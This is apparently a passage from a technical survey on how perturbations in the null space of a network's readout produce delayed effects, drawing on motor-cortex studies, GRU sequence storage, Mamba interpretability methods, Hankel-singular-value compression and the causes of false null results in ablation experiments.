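Two-unit networks show why the readout matters as much as the connections. In one, a source unit drives a sink unit with strength w, and the sink drives neither unit. The network's output controls the acceleration of a hand along a line. Schimel and colleagues found a preparation index of about 0.54 when the output was read from the sink, making the source the null direction, and about 0 when it was read from the source, making the sink the null direction.

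The equations explain the difference. Suppose we add 1 to the source and measure time t in units of the neurons' time constant. The source then decays as e^(−t), and the change in the sink is

w t e^(−t)

After a change to the source, an output that reads the sink doesn't change at first. Its change peaks at about 0.37w after one time constant, and the square of the change integrates to w²/4 over all later times. A change to the sink never affects an output that reads the source, because the connection runs from source to sink, as in the shift register read at cell 5.

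When the output read the sink, preparation placed activity in the source, and the network's own dynamics then moved the hand. The total cost was about 1.5 times lower than when the output read the source. In a third two-unit network, the units drive each other with opposite signs, so activity in either unit rotates into the other. Its preparation index was about 0.58 whichever unit the output read.

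### Predicting preparation from α and β

Schimel and colleagues define α as the average of δᵀQδ over perturbations δ of length 1 in the null space of the readout. These perturbations have no immediate effect on the output, so α measures only delayed effects. A second number, β, measures how strongly activity from random starting states tends to appear along the readout. If β is high, inputs during the movement can control the output easily, so preparing beforehand helps less.

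Schimel and colleagues generated many large networks of the same type with different connection strengths and time scales, and made them linear so that α and β would be well defined. A weighted sum of α and β, with a positive weight for α and a negative one for β, predicted the preparation index of networks left out of the fit with an R² of 0.93. Without refitting, the same formula explained 69 percent of the variation across other kinds of networks, including randomly connected ones and ones that mainly oscillate.

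α alone explained only 34.8 percent of the variation, and β alone only 30.4 percent. This may be because α and β can rise together but have opposite effects on preparation, so each partly hides the other's effect when considered alone. In the source and sink network, for example, when the output reads the sink, α is w²/4 and β is w²/4 + 1/2, so a stronger connection raises both.

The best formula may depend on the type of network. In the two-unit example, α − β is −1/2 whichever unit the output reads from, so it cannot explain why only one network prepares. The ratio α/β can, since it is w²/(w² + 2) when the output reads from the sink and 0 when it reads from the source. Schimel and colleagues also found that the ratio predicted preparation better than the difference in two-unit networks, but they make no claim about the exact form of the relationship.

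Since α is an average, a low value does not rule out a strong delayed effect. In a network with 198 null directions, one direction with a total effect of 19.8 and 197 with no effect would give an α of only 0.1. The preparation index is also limited because it describes what an ideal controller would do when given the timing of the go signal in advance. When Schimel and colleagues penalized fast changes in the inputs instead of large inputs, the neurons' activity looked quite different, but preparation still occurred.

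### Recordings from the motor cortex

The idea that the brain uses a null space in this way predates these models. Kaufman and colleagues recorded neurons in the premotor and primary motor cortex while monkeys reached for targets. They proposed in 2014 that monkeys can prepare a reach without moving because the preparatory activity cancels in the connection from cortex to muscle. Lebedev objected in *Cortical activity in the null space* (2017) that this model appears to contradict some earlier findings. The idea has still become influential, and the review *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024) explains that in such theories, activity that does not directly drive the output is essential to the overall computation.

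In *Motor cortical visuomotor feedback activity is initially isolated from downstream targets*, Stavisky, Kao and colleagues (2017) studied how macaques correct a movement in progress. When the macaques saw visual feedback indicating that something had disturbed the movement, the neurons' response began in output-null patterns and entered output-potent ones later.

In an ordinary reach, researchers can only estimate how the cortex drives the arm. Stavisky and colleagues therefore also used a brain-machine interface, in which a computer moves a cursor according to the recorded activity. The experimenters know exactly how the interface converts activity into cursor movement, so they can be certain which firing patterns are null, meaning that they don't move the cursor.

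Even so, an exact readout shows only the immediate effect of each pattern. Whether a null pattern affects later outputs also depends on how the brain transforms it, which the interface does not specify.

The order of events also cannot show whether null activity causes the correction it precedes and predicts. Another brain area could send one signal that produces the null activity and a separate, later signal that drives the movement. In that case, removing the null activity would not change the correction. The visual disturbance was an intervention, but it changed an input to the brain and so could have affected both pathways. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change the null activity itself and keep the later inputs the same.

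The networks simulated by Schimel and colleagues can make a reach with no preparation, so the reach alone doesn't show that an earlier state caused it. The evidence for delayed effects is stronger in the simulated networks than in the recordings because researchers can perturb the simulated state directly and compare two otherwise identical runs.

### Large immediate effects that vanish

A perturbation can also have a large immediate effect and almost no later effect. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues found this in networks whose main patterns of activity are nearly perpendicular to the readout.

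A recurrent network's output can be written as the product of the readout vector's length, the state vector's length, and the correlation between the two vectors. If two networks produce the same output with equally strong activity, the one with a readout ten times as long must have a tenth of the correlation. Training from small output weights led to "aligned" networks, in which the strongest patterns of activity produce the output, while training from large output weights led to "oblique" networks, in which weaker patterns produce it.

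One task was to generate a signal that rotates clockwise or counterclockwise, depending on an initial pulse. In the aligned network, the two strongest patterns of activity, or principal components, reconstructed the output almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). In the oblique network, the top two reconstructed almost none of it (R² = 0.005), and it took eight components to exceed an R² of 0.9.

Schuessler and colleagues then pushed the state once along either the output weights or the first principal component, by the same distance in each case, and let the network keep running. In the oblique network, the push along the output weights made the output jump to about 80, but the output then returned to its unperturbed course. The push along the principal component caused a much smaller jump but permanently shifted the timing of the oscillation. In the aligned network, both pushes had lasting effects.

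The timing shift persists because the network generates its own rhythm. A push along the cycle moves the network to a state it would otherwise have reached slightly earlier or later, and the task provides no signal that would restore the old timing. In a linear approximation along the run, this direction has an eigenvalue of 1 over each full cycle, so the perturbation does not shrink and its effect summed over time grows without limit.

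Schuessler and colleagues compared directions more systematically by varying the time, size and exact direction of the pushes. They measured the error on the original task, leaving out at least the first five time units after each push. In aligned networks, pushes along the output weights and along the two strongest components caused similar later errors. In oblique networks, pushes along the output weights caused much smaller errors than pushes along the two strongest components. Both results held across all five tasks they tested.

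### How the network cancels the jump

The oblique networks learned to cancel the jump because Schuessler and colleagues trained them with noise. Large output weights amplify any noise along the readout, so training produced a negative feedback loop that made fluctuations in that direction weaker than in random directions. The positive feedback that maintains the main activity runs through almost perpendicular directions, so the network can suppress these fluctuations without disrupting the main activity.

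A linear model with two separate cells gives a similar contrast. Suppose the first cell has a readout weight of 10 and keeps 10 percent of its contents at each step, while the second has a weight of 1 and keeps 99 percent. A unit change to the first cell alters the output by 10, then 1, then 0.1 over successive steps. A unit change to the second alters the output by 1 at first and by 0.90 10 steps later.

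| Cell | Effect at lag 0 | Total effect over all lags | Total effect from lag 5 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 101 | 0.00000001 |
| Second | 1 | 50.3 | 45.4 |

The Gramian includes lag 0, so it ranks the first cell above the second. Leaving out the first five outputs reverses the ranking. A large total effect, even over an infinite horizon, therefore does not imply a delayed effect.

### Are brains and ordinary networks oblique?

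According to Schuessler and colleagues, standard machine-learning software starts training with large output weights, which leads to oblique networks, or to unstable solutions if there is no noise during training. The vanishing jump may therefore be common in recurrent networks trained with default settings. However, the tests covered small networks on neuroscience tasks, not language models.

Schuessler and colleagues also looked for the two regimes in recordings from monkeys. They measured the correlation between the readout and the neural activity. They also divided the number of components needed to reconstruct the output by the number needed to capture 90 percent of the activity's variance. A low correlation and a high ratio indicate oblique dynamics.

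| Recordings | Correlation | Ratio of components |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling by hand | 0.04 to 0.07 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Reaching to targets and through a maze | 0.13 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Brain-machine interface | 0.17 to 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.06 in the two largest data sets |

The recordings form a gradual order, without the sharp separation seen in the simulations. Part of the difference could come from the data, since the cycling recordings are averaged over many trials and the others are single trials. Alignment is also higher for brain-machine interfaces partly because experimenters typically choose a readout that lies within the strongest patterns of activity. An interface therefore provides an exact readout, but null and potent activity may interact differently during natural movements.

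### A GRU that stores a sequence and emits it later

Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, studied delayed outputs in GRUs. Each network reads up to nine tokens drawn at random from 30 symbols, then a start signal, and must then repeat the tokens in order. During generation, each output becomes the network's next input. Networks with 48 cells repeated 95 percent of the test sequences without error, those with 64 cells repeated 97 percent, and larger ones repeated nearly all of them.

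Csordás and colleagues changed the hidden state at the last input token, let the network run, and scored the sequence it then produced. The output at the last input token itself has no meaning for the task, because training ignored the outputs during the reading phase. A change to the ninth token of the produced sequence can count as a success only after the network has emitted the first eight.

Csordás and colleagues tested three ideas about how the hidden state stores the tokens of a sequence. The first was that each position has its own set of directions. To test this, they trained a rotation of the state to assign directions to positions, then swapped the state's values along the directions for selected positions with those from another sequence. If the idea is right, the network should output a mixture of the two sequences. The second idea was that directions belong to pairs of neighboring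 tokens. The third was that every position uses the same directions but at a different scale, which they call an onion representation.

| Cells | Positions | Neighboring pairs | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The single-position test was harder than the other two because it replaced about half of the tokens at once. The pair and onion tests each replaced only one token, so it is fairer to compare their results at 64 cells, which were 1 percent and 87 percent.

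### How an onion delays an effect

In the smallest networks, all the gates close gradually as the sequence comes in, so each new token enters the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues propose that the output depends on the token with the largest scale, which is initially the first. When the network receives this token back as input, it removes the token's contribution from the state, and the second token then has the largest scale.

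Suppose the tokens a, b and c are each stored along their own direction, with scales 1, 0.3 and 0.09. The state is then a + 0.3b + 0.09c. To replace b with d, we add 0.3(d − b). The network still emits a first, because 1 is larger than 0.3, and then d and c.

The perturbation in this example immediately raises the score of d by 0.3 and lowers that of b by the same amount, so it is not in the null space of the readout. The first emitted token stays the same only because a has a higher score than either. Whether the perturbation counts as having an immediate effect therefore depends on whether the researcher compares scores or emitted tokens. The delay in the motor-cortex models is different because the contributions to the output cancel exactly.

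The example also shows how feedback can limit a perturbation's effect. If the network receives its own output d, it subtracts d from the state and correctly emits c next. If it receives b, as in teacher forcing with the original tokens, it subtracts 0.3b, even though that term is no longer in the state. The state becomes 0.3d − 0.3b + 0.09c, and the network emits d again. Fixed inputs therefore make the edit look more disruptive than it is in normal use.

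### What the successful edits establish

Csordás and colleagues kept the GRU's weights fixed but trained the edits on its later outputs. A sufficiently flexible edit might succeed without matching how the network stores its tokens. Two results are evidence against this for the small networks. When Csordás and colleagues removed the exponential change of scale with position, accuracy at 64 cells fell from 87 to 21 percent. The method that failed to find separate directions in small networks also did find them in networks of the same size that learned to copy without receiving their own outputs. The failure therefore came from how the original networks store tokens rather than from a general weakness of the method with small states.

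In the large networks, swapping the directions for single positions worked perfectly at 1,024 cells, but the onion edit also worked 94 percent of the time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the onion edit can imitate the large networks because their gates also close in sequence, though more sharply. An edit that produces the intended delayed output shows that the edited state affects that output, but more than one description of the stored information may fit the results.

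In the 64-cell networks, a linear probe, a small neural network, and a GRU that did not receive its own outputs all failed to recover the whole sequence from the final state. A probe that removed one token at a time was right about 98 percent of the time, so the other probes' failure did not mean that the information was missing.

Onion storage lets a network repeat a sequence in forward or reverse order but not retrieve an arbitrary item directly. The task was simple, and only the smallest GRUs relied on onion storage alone. Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs, though they expect similar storage in LSTMs and consider it possible in state-space models.

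## What do measurements on trained state-space models show?

The GRU experiments edited a hidden state and scored the network's later outputs. Several studies of trained state-space models instead use model coefficients, derivatives or probes to estimate how the state relates to later outputs. This takes far less compute than rerunning the model for every possible edit, but each method relies on assumptions about how effects add up.

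### The Influence Score

To find out which tokens matter most to a Mamba layer, Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, gave each token an Influence Score. If A_j, B_j and C_j are the layer's matrices at step j, the score of the token at step k adds up the sizes of its effects on the layer's outputs, from step k to the end of the sequence:

‖C_k B_k‖ + ‖C_(k+1) B_k‖ + ‖C_(k+2) A_(k+1) B_k‖ + ...

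The size ‖M‖ of a matrix M is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first term measures the token's immediate effect, and the others measure its delayed effects.

The algorithm avoids computing every term separately by working backward through the sequence. It keeps a list f with one number per state cell, all zero at the last token. For each earlier token k it first updates the list:

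f ← |C_(k+1)| + |A_(k+1)| f

The bars replace every entry with its absolute value, so each number in f is a cell's total weight in all later outputs. Multiplying f by |B_k|, cell by cell, gives the delayed part of the score, and multiplying |C_k| by |B_k| gives the immediate part. Adding both parts over all cells gives the token's score in that layer. This resembles the recursion for the observability Gramian, with absolute values in place of squares.

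The algorithm takes absolute values, so its scores don't account for cancellation. In the two-cell model with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.899, it gives a score of 21.9 both to a token that writes (1, −1) and to one that writes (1, 1). Over a long text, the first token changes the outputs by a total of 0.1 and the second by 19.9.

The formula omits a decay factor, so even the second token's score is too high. When a Mamba layer reads the state at step k+1, it has already multiplied the old contents by A_(k+1), so the second term should be ‖C_(k+1) A_(k+1) B_k‖. Every later term also lacks a factor. The error is small for cells that keep most of their contents at each step, but for a cell that keeps only a tenth, the formula overstates each delayed effect tenfold. The published algorithm also uses B before the layer multiplies it by the token's step size Δ, so a token that the layer barely writes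 into the state can score as high as one that it writes strongly.

Mabrok and Zafari justify summing a token's effects over all positions by noting that vision models average the outputs at every position before classifying an image. Mamba language models instead predict the next token separately at each position. Even in a vision model, an effect of +1 at one position and −1 at another would cancel in the average but add 2 to the score. For a language model, the score is at best a rough total of a token's influence on the rest of the text and doesn't measure its influence on any particular word.

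### What the scores showed about depth and recency

Mabrok and Zafari computed the score in three Mamba models. One has 130 million parameters in 24 layers. The other two each have 2.8 billion parameters in 64 layers but were trained on different text. One of these, mamba-2.8b-slimpj, was trained on the filtered SlimPajama collection. Scores rose steeply with depth in all three models.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Late to early |
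|---|---|---|---|---|
| mamba-130m | 19 | 75 | 217 | 11.4 |
| mamba-2.8b | 43 | 190 | 283 | 6.7 |
| mamba-2.8b-slimpj | 73 | 250 | 457 | 6.3 |

The conclusion that the middle and late layers do most of the state processing relies on a score computed from each layer's raw output, before a gate and an output matrix turn that output into a contribution to the rest of the model. Scores from different layers are not on a common scale, because multiplying a layer's raw output by 10 and dividing its output matrix by 10 would raise its score tenfold without changing any prediction.

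The evidence for a recency effect is weaker. Prompts with the critical information at the end had higher mean scores than prompts with it at the beginning, 282 against 254 in mamba-2.8b-slimpj. Mabrok and Zafari infer that the last tokens influence the next word most, and advise users to put important instructions last. But each mean covers a whole prompt and the text generated from it, so it doesn't show which tokens scored highest. The prompts also differed in wording.

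Scores by position, however, were lower for generated tokens, at 0.75 to 0.97 times those of the prompt tokens before them. The method may explain part of this gap, because it adds up effects on later outputs and a token near the end has few of them. For a cell that keeps 99 percent of its contents at each step, the effects of a unit write add up to 63 over 100 outputs but only 9.6 over 10.

None of the paper's six experiments compares the score with a measured change in the model's output. One adds typos and other noise to the prompts but records the change in the score rather than in the predictions. It is therefore unknown whether a token with a high score affects later text more than one with a low score.

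### How a Jacobian lens counts later effects

A lens translates a vector inside a language model into words. Each block of the model reads from and adds to the residual stream, which holds a vector for each token. After the last block, the model uses this vector to predict the next word. The simplest lens, the logit lens, applies this final prediction step to an intermediate vector, skipping the remaining blocks. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced for transformers in 2026, first multiplies the vector by an average derivative to estimate how the remaining blocks would change it.

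Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, adapted this lens to Mamba. For each text, they add up the final residual vectors at all positions to get a total Z. They differentiate Z with respect to the residual vector h_t at an earlier block, then average the result over positions t and over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂Z/∂h_t

Z includes position t and all later positions, so the Jacobian lens counts delayed effects. Unlike the Influence Score, it adds them with their signs, so a change that raises a word's score at one position and lowers it by the same amount at the next contributes nothing to J. The lens also doesn't separate immediate effects from delayed ones, because it keeps only their sum. Wang and Reid cut the texts to 128 tokens and left out the first 16 positions and the last one, so the fit covers lags of at most 110 positions.

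The lens for the recurrent state has two versions. The full-path lens differentiates Z with respect to the state itself, so it includes every route from the state to the final block, both through the present output and through the same block's later states. The readout-only lens keeps only the route through the present output. Within that block, the full-path lens corresponds to a horizon that runs to the end of the text, and the readout-only lens corresponds to a horizon of 1. If a direction lies in the null space of the readout at some position, that position contributes nothing to the readout-only lens for that direction. The readout-only lens can still include delays in higher blocks, which may store the present output and use it later.

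### What the state lens recovered

Wang and Reid tested whether the lenses could find the intermediate concepts a model needs to reach an answer. One prompt asks which country borders the US state that contains the Space Needle. The intermediate concept is Seattle, and the answer is Canada. The 551 prompts fall into six task families. A lens scores between 0 and 1 depending on how highly it ranks the intermediate concepts among all the words in the vocabulary, using each concept's best rank across blocks.

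When the higher-scoring state lens was chosen for each family, it beat the residual lens on all six families in Mamba-2, five each in Mamba-1 and one version of Mamba-3, and four in another version of Mamba-3. This selection favors the state lenses, and Wang and Reid don't claim that every difference is statistically significant. In Mamba-2, however, the full-path lens alone beat the residual lens on all six families.

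| Task family in Mamba-2 | Residual lens | Full-path state lens | Both combined | State lens with cells scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual mapping | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
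| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

Scrambling the cells before applying the lens removes most of its success, so the result depends on which cell holds which value. On poetry, however, both the score and the gap to the control are small.

A concept can stay readable in the state when it is no longer readable in the residual stream. In the Space Needle prompt, the state lens at block 28 of Mamba-2 ranks Seattle first from the end of "Needle" to the last token. In the residual stream, Seattle falls out of the top 100 at every block while the model processes "its northern border", then returns to first place at the last token. This pattern is consistent with the state storing the concept for later use. But in a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, May never enters the state lens's top 100, and the model still correctly answers 5. A concept's absence from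 the lens therefore doesn't show that the model lacks it.

The number of blocks examined also matters. With a small selection of Mamba-1's blocks, the full-path lens found an average of 0.3 earlier words among its top five guesses near the end of an 80-word list. With 63 blocks, it found 7.5, and the readout-only lens found 7.8. Including the routes through later states therefore did not help decode more words, but this comparison doesn't measure how strongly those routes affect the output.

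Wang and Reid also ran causal tests of whether the models use what the lenses decode, with mixed results. Steering the state could make the models name a chosen concept, but removing the directions the lens picked out from Mamba-2's state left all 37 initially correct answers unchanged.

### Did the model fail to store the answer or fail to read it?

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, showed how a simplified Mamba layer without decay can hold many facts until a matching query arrives. The layer stores each fact's content x_i together with a key vector B_i. When a query sets the readout vector C, the output is

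x_1 (B_1 · C) + x_2 (B_2 · C) + ...

If C matches one key and is perpendicular to the others, the layer outputs only the fact stored under that key. With many facts, the keys can't all be perpendicular to each other, so other facts interfere with the output. Koren and colleagues found that the memory needed for reliable recall grows in proportion to the number of facts and with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

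A wrong answer can mean that the fact is missing from the state or that the readout fails to extract it. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, separated these explanations in two Mamba-2 models with 8 and 7.3 billion parameters. Each prompt named a person and then listed a phonebook, and the model had to return that person's number. Because the name came first, the model did not need to keep the other entries in its state. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

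To see what the state contained, Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained linear probes on states recorded after the target entry. With the word "target" in the prompt, the probes recovered the right profession more accurately and from much earlier layers. They conclude that the models failed to store the answer. The probe results alone do not establish this, because linear probes also failed on the small GRUs, where another kind of probe could recover the stored sequence.

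An intervention on the gate Δ gives stronger evidence. Δ is the token's step size, and it sets how strongly a layer writes the token into the state and how much older content it erases. Copying the gate values for the phone number's ten digits from the run with "target" into the run without it raised accuracy nearly to the level of the run with "target". This changed how the layers processed the digits but left the question at the end the same, so the models could evidently read the number once they had stored it properly.

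The storage problem came from the order in which layers process a token. Without the extra word, a probe could not reliably distinguish the target's digits from other digits until nearly ten layers had processed them, and the gates did not reflect the difference until several layers later. Many of the layers that mattered for storage were in the early and middle parts of the model, where the gates did not yet favor the target.

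### Hankel singular values

The observability Gramian Q would not reveal such a storage failure, because it takes no account of the inputs. For a linear model with fixed matrices, the controllability Gramian measures what the inputs put into the state:

P = BBᵀ + A BBᵀ Aᵀ + A² BBᵀ (Aᵀ)² + ...

If the inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, P is the long-run covariance matrix of the state. The Hankel singular values, written σ_1, σ_2 and so on from largest to smallest, are the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ, the product of the two Gramians.

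Consider a single cell that keeps a fraction λ of its contents at each step, with write weight b and readout weight c. Then P is b²/(1 − λ²), Q is c²/(1 − λ²), and σ is |bc|/(1 − λ²). A small σ can therefore come from a small b, a small c, or moderately small values of both. With λ = 0.9, three quite different cells have the same σ:

| Write weight b | Readout weight c | P | Q | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
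| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0005 | 5.26 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 5.26 | 0.0005 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.053 |

Inputs drive the first cell only weakly, and the second cell has little effect on the output. Adding 1 to the first cell has a total effect of 5.26, compared with 0.0005 for the second. Ablating a cell, however, removes only the value it holds, so with random inputs the average total effect is P times Q, or σ², which is 0.0028 for all three cells. A small Hankel singular value therefore predicts a small average effect for a single ablation but is of little use for predicting the effect of adding a fixed-size vector.

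For a larger model, a change of coordinates can turn P and Q into the same diagonal matrix, with the Hankel singular values on the diagonal. The new coordinates are called balanced coordinates. Measuring the cells in different units can change the eigenvalues of Q but not the Hankel singular values, because the changes in P and Q offset each other.

Hankel singular values include delayed effects on the output without discounting them. In the two-mode model with decay factors of 0.9 and 0.5, they are 5.98 and 0.62 if each input enters along (1, 1). If each input enters along (1, −1), it has no immediate effect on the output, but the values are still 4.72 and 0.79.

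### How far can a trained layer shrink?

Balanced truncation keeps the coordinates with the largest Hankel singular values and deletes the rest. If r of n coordinates remain, the change in the layer's output is at most

2 ‖u‖ (σ_(r+1) + ... + σ_n)

where ‖u‖ is the square root of the summed squares of all inputs. The output change is measured in the same way over the whole sequence, so the bound includes delayed effects. It applies to one layer, though, and doesn't show how much the whole model's accuracy will fall.

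Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, found that ordinary training leaves many Hankel singular values of similar size, which means that few coordinates are safe to delete. They therefore added the sum of these values to the training loss, which pushes most of them toward zero. The table gives test accuracy in percent after truncation. The first two tasks have ten possible answers and the others have two.

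| Task | Ordinary, 80% removed | Regularized, 80% removed | Ordinary, 90% removed | Regularized, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 21.1 | 81.4 | 9.8 | 51.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 11.1 | 98.9 | 10.6 | 87.0 |
| Film reviews | 51.3 | 87.0 | 50.0 | 86.4 |
| Connected paths | 50.4 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
| Connected paths, long version | 50.2 | 54.0 | 50.1 | 52.0 |

The method worked on the first three tasks but left accuracy near chance on both path tasks. On the longer path task, regularized models still reached 87.7 percent accuracy with 60 percent of the state removed, compared with 56.1 percent for unregularized models. On the shorter one, regularization barely changed the distribution of the Hankel singular values.

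Chahine and colleagues truncated linear recurrent layers during training, then kept training the smaller model. On small photographs, they reduced the state from 384 cells to an average of 57 per layer, and accuracy fell from 86.5 to 84.4 percent. Models trained at the smaller size from the start reached 78.2 percent. On handwritten digits, reducing the state from 256 cells to about 13 lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 95.9 percent, while models trained small from the start reached 92.6 percent. On film reviews and the shorter path task, models trained small from the start did slightly better than the most strongly truncated ones.

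The two groups disagree about how much regularization lowers accuracy and slows training. In tests by Chahine and colleagues on handwritten digits, regularization reduced accuracy to 95.9 percent even before truncation and made training more than ten times slower. Schwerdtner and colleagues designed a faster way to compute the Gramians for their own layers and kept accuracy near 99 percent on the same task after removing 80 percent of the state. The architectures differ, so these tests don't show which result would hold for another model.

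All of these compression results come from layers with fixed matrices. For Mamba layers, Chahine and colleagues propose first averaging the dynamics over many inputs. Averaging the readout could hide a memory cell that the layer reads only after a rare cue. If the cell's readout weight is 1 for one token in a hundred and 0 for the rest, the average weight is 0.01. Squaring that average gives an effect 100 times smaller than the true average squared effect. Truncation could therefore delete the cell, even though the model's output depends on it when the cue appears.

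## When does scoring only the immediate output produce a false null result?

The ablation δ = −v(vᵀh) removes the direction of a unit vector v from the hidden state h. In a linear model, it changes the output at lag 0 by

−(Cv)(vᵀh)

and the output at lag j by

−(C A^j v)(vᵀh)

The immediate and delayed effects are both zero if vᵀh, the state's component along v, is zero. The immediate effect is also zero if Cv is zero, even if C A^j v is not. An immediate score of zero therefore doesn't show which factor was zero or whether later outputs would have changed.

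### Four causes of a null result

The direction v may be inactive on the tested inputs. If a network uses v to keep track of open quotation marks and the test texts contain none, vᵀh may be zero throughout, and ablating v then changes nothing. Mean ablation, which replaces the component along v with its average over many texts instead of zero, can also make v look inactive. If the component stays at its average on every test text, replacing it has no effect, even if the component is large.

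Perturbing the state along a direction v may leave the readout unchanged at the lag the researcher scores. Immediate scoring misses the effect when Cv is zero but C A^j v is non-zero for some later lag j.

If the direction v has no path to the output, C A^j v is zero at every lag j and the null result is correct.

Finally, other components may compensate for the ablated one. Suppose two cells both hold 3 and the output is the larger of the two. Ablating either cell leaves the output at 3, but ablating both lowers it to 0. A later component can also rebuild what the ablation removed. In a linear model, C A^j δ already adds up every path to the output. Compensation is therefore a separate cause only if the model or the score includes a nonlinear step, such as choosing the most probable token.

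A false null result comes purely from scoring too early only when the perturbation lies in a direction hidden from the immediate output. A researcher can correct this error by scoring later outputs of the same run. False null results with other causes need different tests.

| Cause | Later outputs of the same run | Test that identifies the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive direction | no effect | vᵀh is near zero on the tested inputs, but adding a fixed vector along v changes an output |
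| Hidden direction | an effect | scoring the later outputs is enough |
| No path to the output | no effect | v is active, but O_n v = 0 |
| Compensation | often no effect | the ablation has an effect once the researcher also ablates the other components or holds them at their original values |

The activity check takes the least computation because vᵀh is available from the original run. The rank test is conclusive only if A and C stay fixed. In a nonlinear or input-dependent model, an untested text might still reveal an effect. Causes can also combine, for example when a direction is inactive on most test texts and hidden from the output on the rest.

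### Controls for inert and repaired ablations

A null result also needs evidence that the intervention had an effect. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment that removed one direction in a transformer to test whether it causes a behavior called derailing. Derailed answers fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 on one half of the data and from 23 to 5 out of 50 on the other. Removing a random direction as a control left the behavior in place but changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 answers, so the control did affect the output. The experiment removed each direction at all 80 layers because later layers can restore a component removed at only one.

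*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports such repair in Ouro, a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it answers. Removing one concept's direction in only the second loop left every previously correct answer correct, because later loops derived the missing content again. The later loops could not restore a wider set of directions, so ablating a single direction underestimates what the second loop contributes.

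In Huginn, another looped model, removing ten directions in the last window of loops left 1 of 28 answers correct, while the same removal one window earlier left 27 correct. These loops repeat over depth rather than over tokens, but the result shows why scoring later outputs doesn't prevent every false null result. The farther an ablation is from the scored output, the more the model can repair its effects.

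### Sixty-four directions and one output

An observable linear model with a 64-dimensional state and one output shows how large the error from scoring only the immediate output can be. Let v_1 point along the readout, and let v_2 to v_64 be perpendicular to it and to one another. Suppose the state has a non-zero component along all 64 directions, and a researcher ablates them one at a time.

Ablating v_1 changes the immediate output. For each of the other 63 directions, Cv is zero, so scoring only the immediate output gives 63 null results, all of them false. The model is observable, so for each of these directions C A^j v is non-zero at some lag j between 1 and 63. Because the direction is active, ablating it changes the output at that lag.

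The count of 63 depends only on the readout's geometry. If A were zero, immediate scoring would give the same 64 results, but all 63 nulls would be true.

How far the horizon must extend depends on the directions as well as the model. In a 64-cell shift register read at cell 1, ablating single cells gives these results:

| Horizon | Ablations with an effect | False nulls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63 |
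| 8 | 8 | 56 |
| 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 63 | 63 | 1 |
| 64 | 64 | 0 |

If the researcher instead chooses 63 random perpendicular directions within the null space of the readout, nearly all of them include a little of cell 2. A horizon of 2 reveals an effect for each of those, but it captures on average only 1/63, or 1.6 percent, of the total squared effect. Measurement noise or a threshold could easily hide an effect this small and produce another null result.

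The example uses the directions least favorable to immediate scoring. Most random directions have some component along the readout. Suppose all 64 directions are random, the state's components along these directions are equal in size, and the researcher calls an effect null when it is below 5 percent of the effect of ablating the readout direction. About 20 of the 64 ablations would then count as null.

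Researchers rarely choose directions at random, though. They often use a probe to find one that encodes information the model will use later. Such information often has to stay in or near the null space until then, so immediate scoring may be most likely to miss the directions that interest researchers most.

### Where published studies intervene and score

Four studies of recurrent language models show how the position at which the output is scored matters. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau traced where a model recalls facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, 2024). Paulo, Marshall and Belrose steered Mamba and RWKV by adding vectors to their activations and states (*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, 2024). Endy, Grosbard and colleagues cut links between tokens (*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, 2025). Mohan, Gupta and colleagues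 zeroed and amplified parts of a single layer (*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, 2026).

| Study | Intervention | Score | Lags covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | activations at one token | answer probability at the end of the prompt | the distance from that token to the end |
| Endy and colleagues | links from chosen tokens to the last one | answer probability at the last token | the distance between the linked tokens |
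| Mohan and colleagues | values in one layer | next-token accuracy | probably lag 0 and later lags, averaged together |
| Paulo and colleagues, story examples | state at the last prompt token | the generated story | lag 0 to the end of the story |

An experiment can produce a false null result if it scores the output only at the intervention step or stops scoring before the effect arrives. Changing an early token and scoring only the final one allows for a delay, but can miss effects that appeared and faded in between.

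### Tracing and cutting the flow of facts

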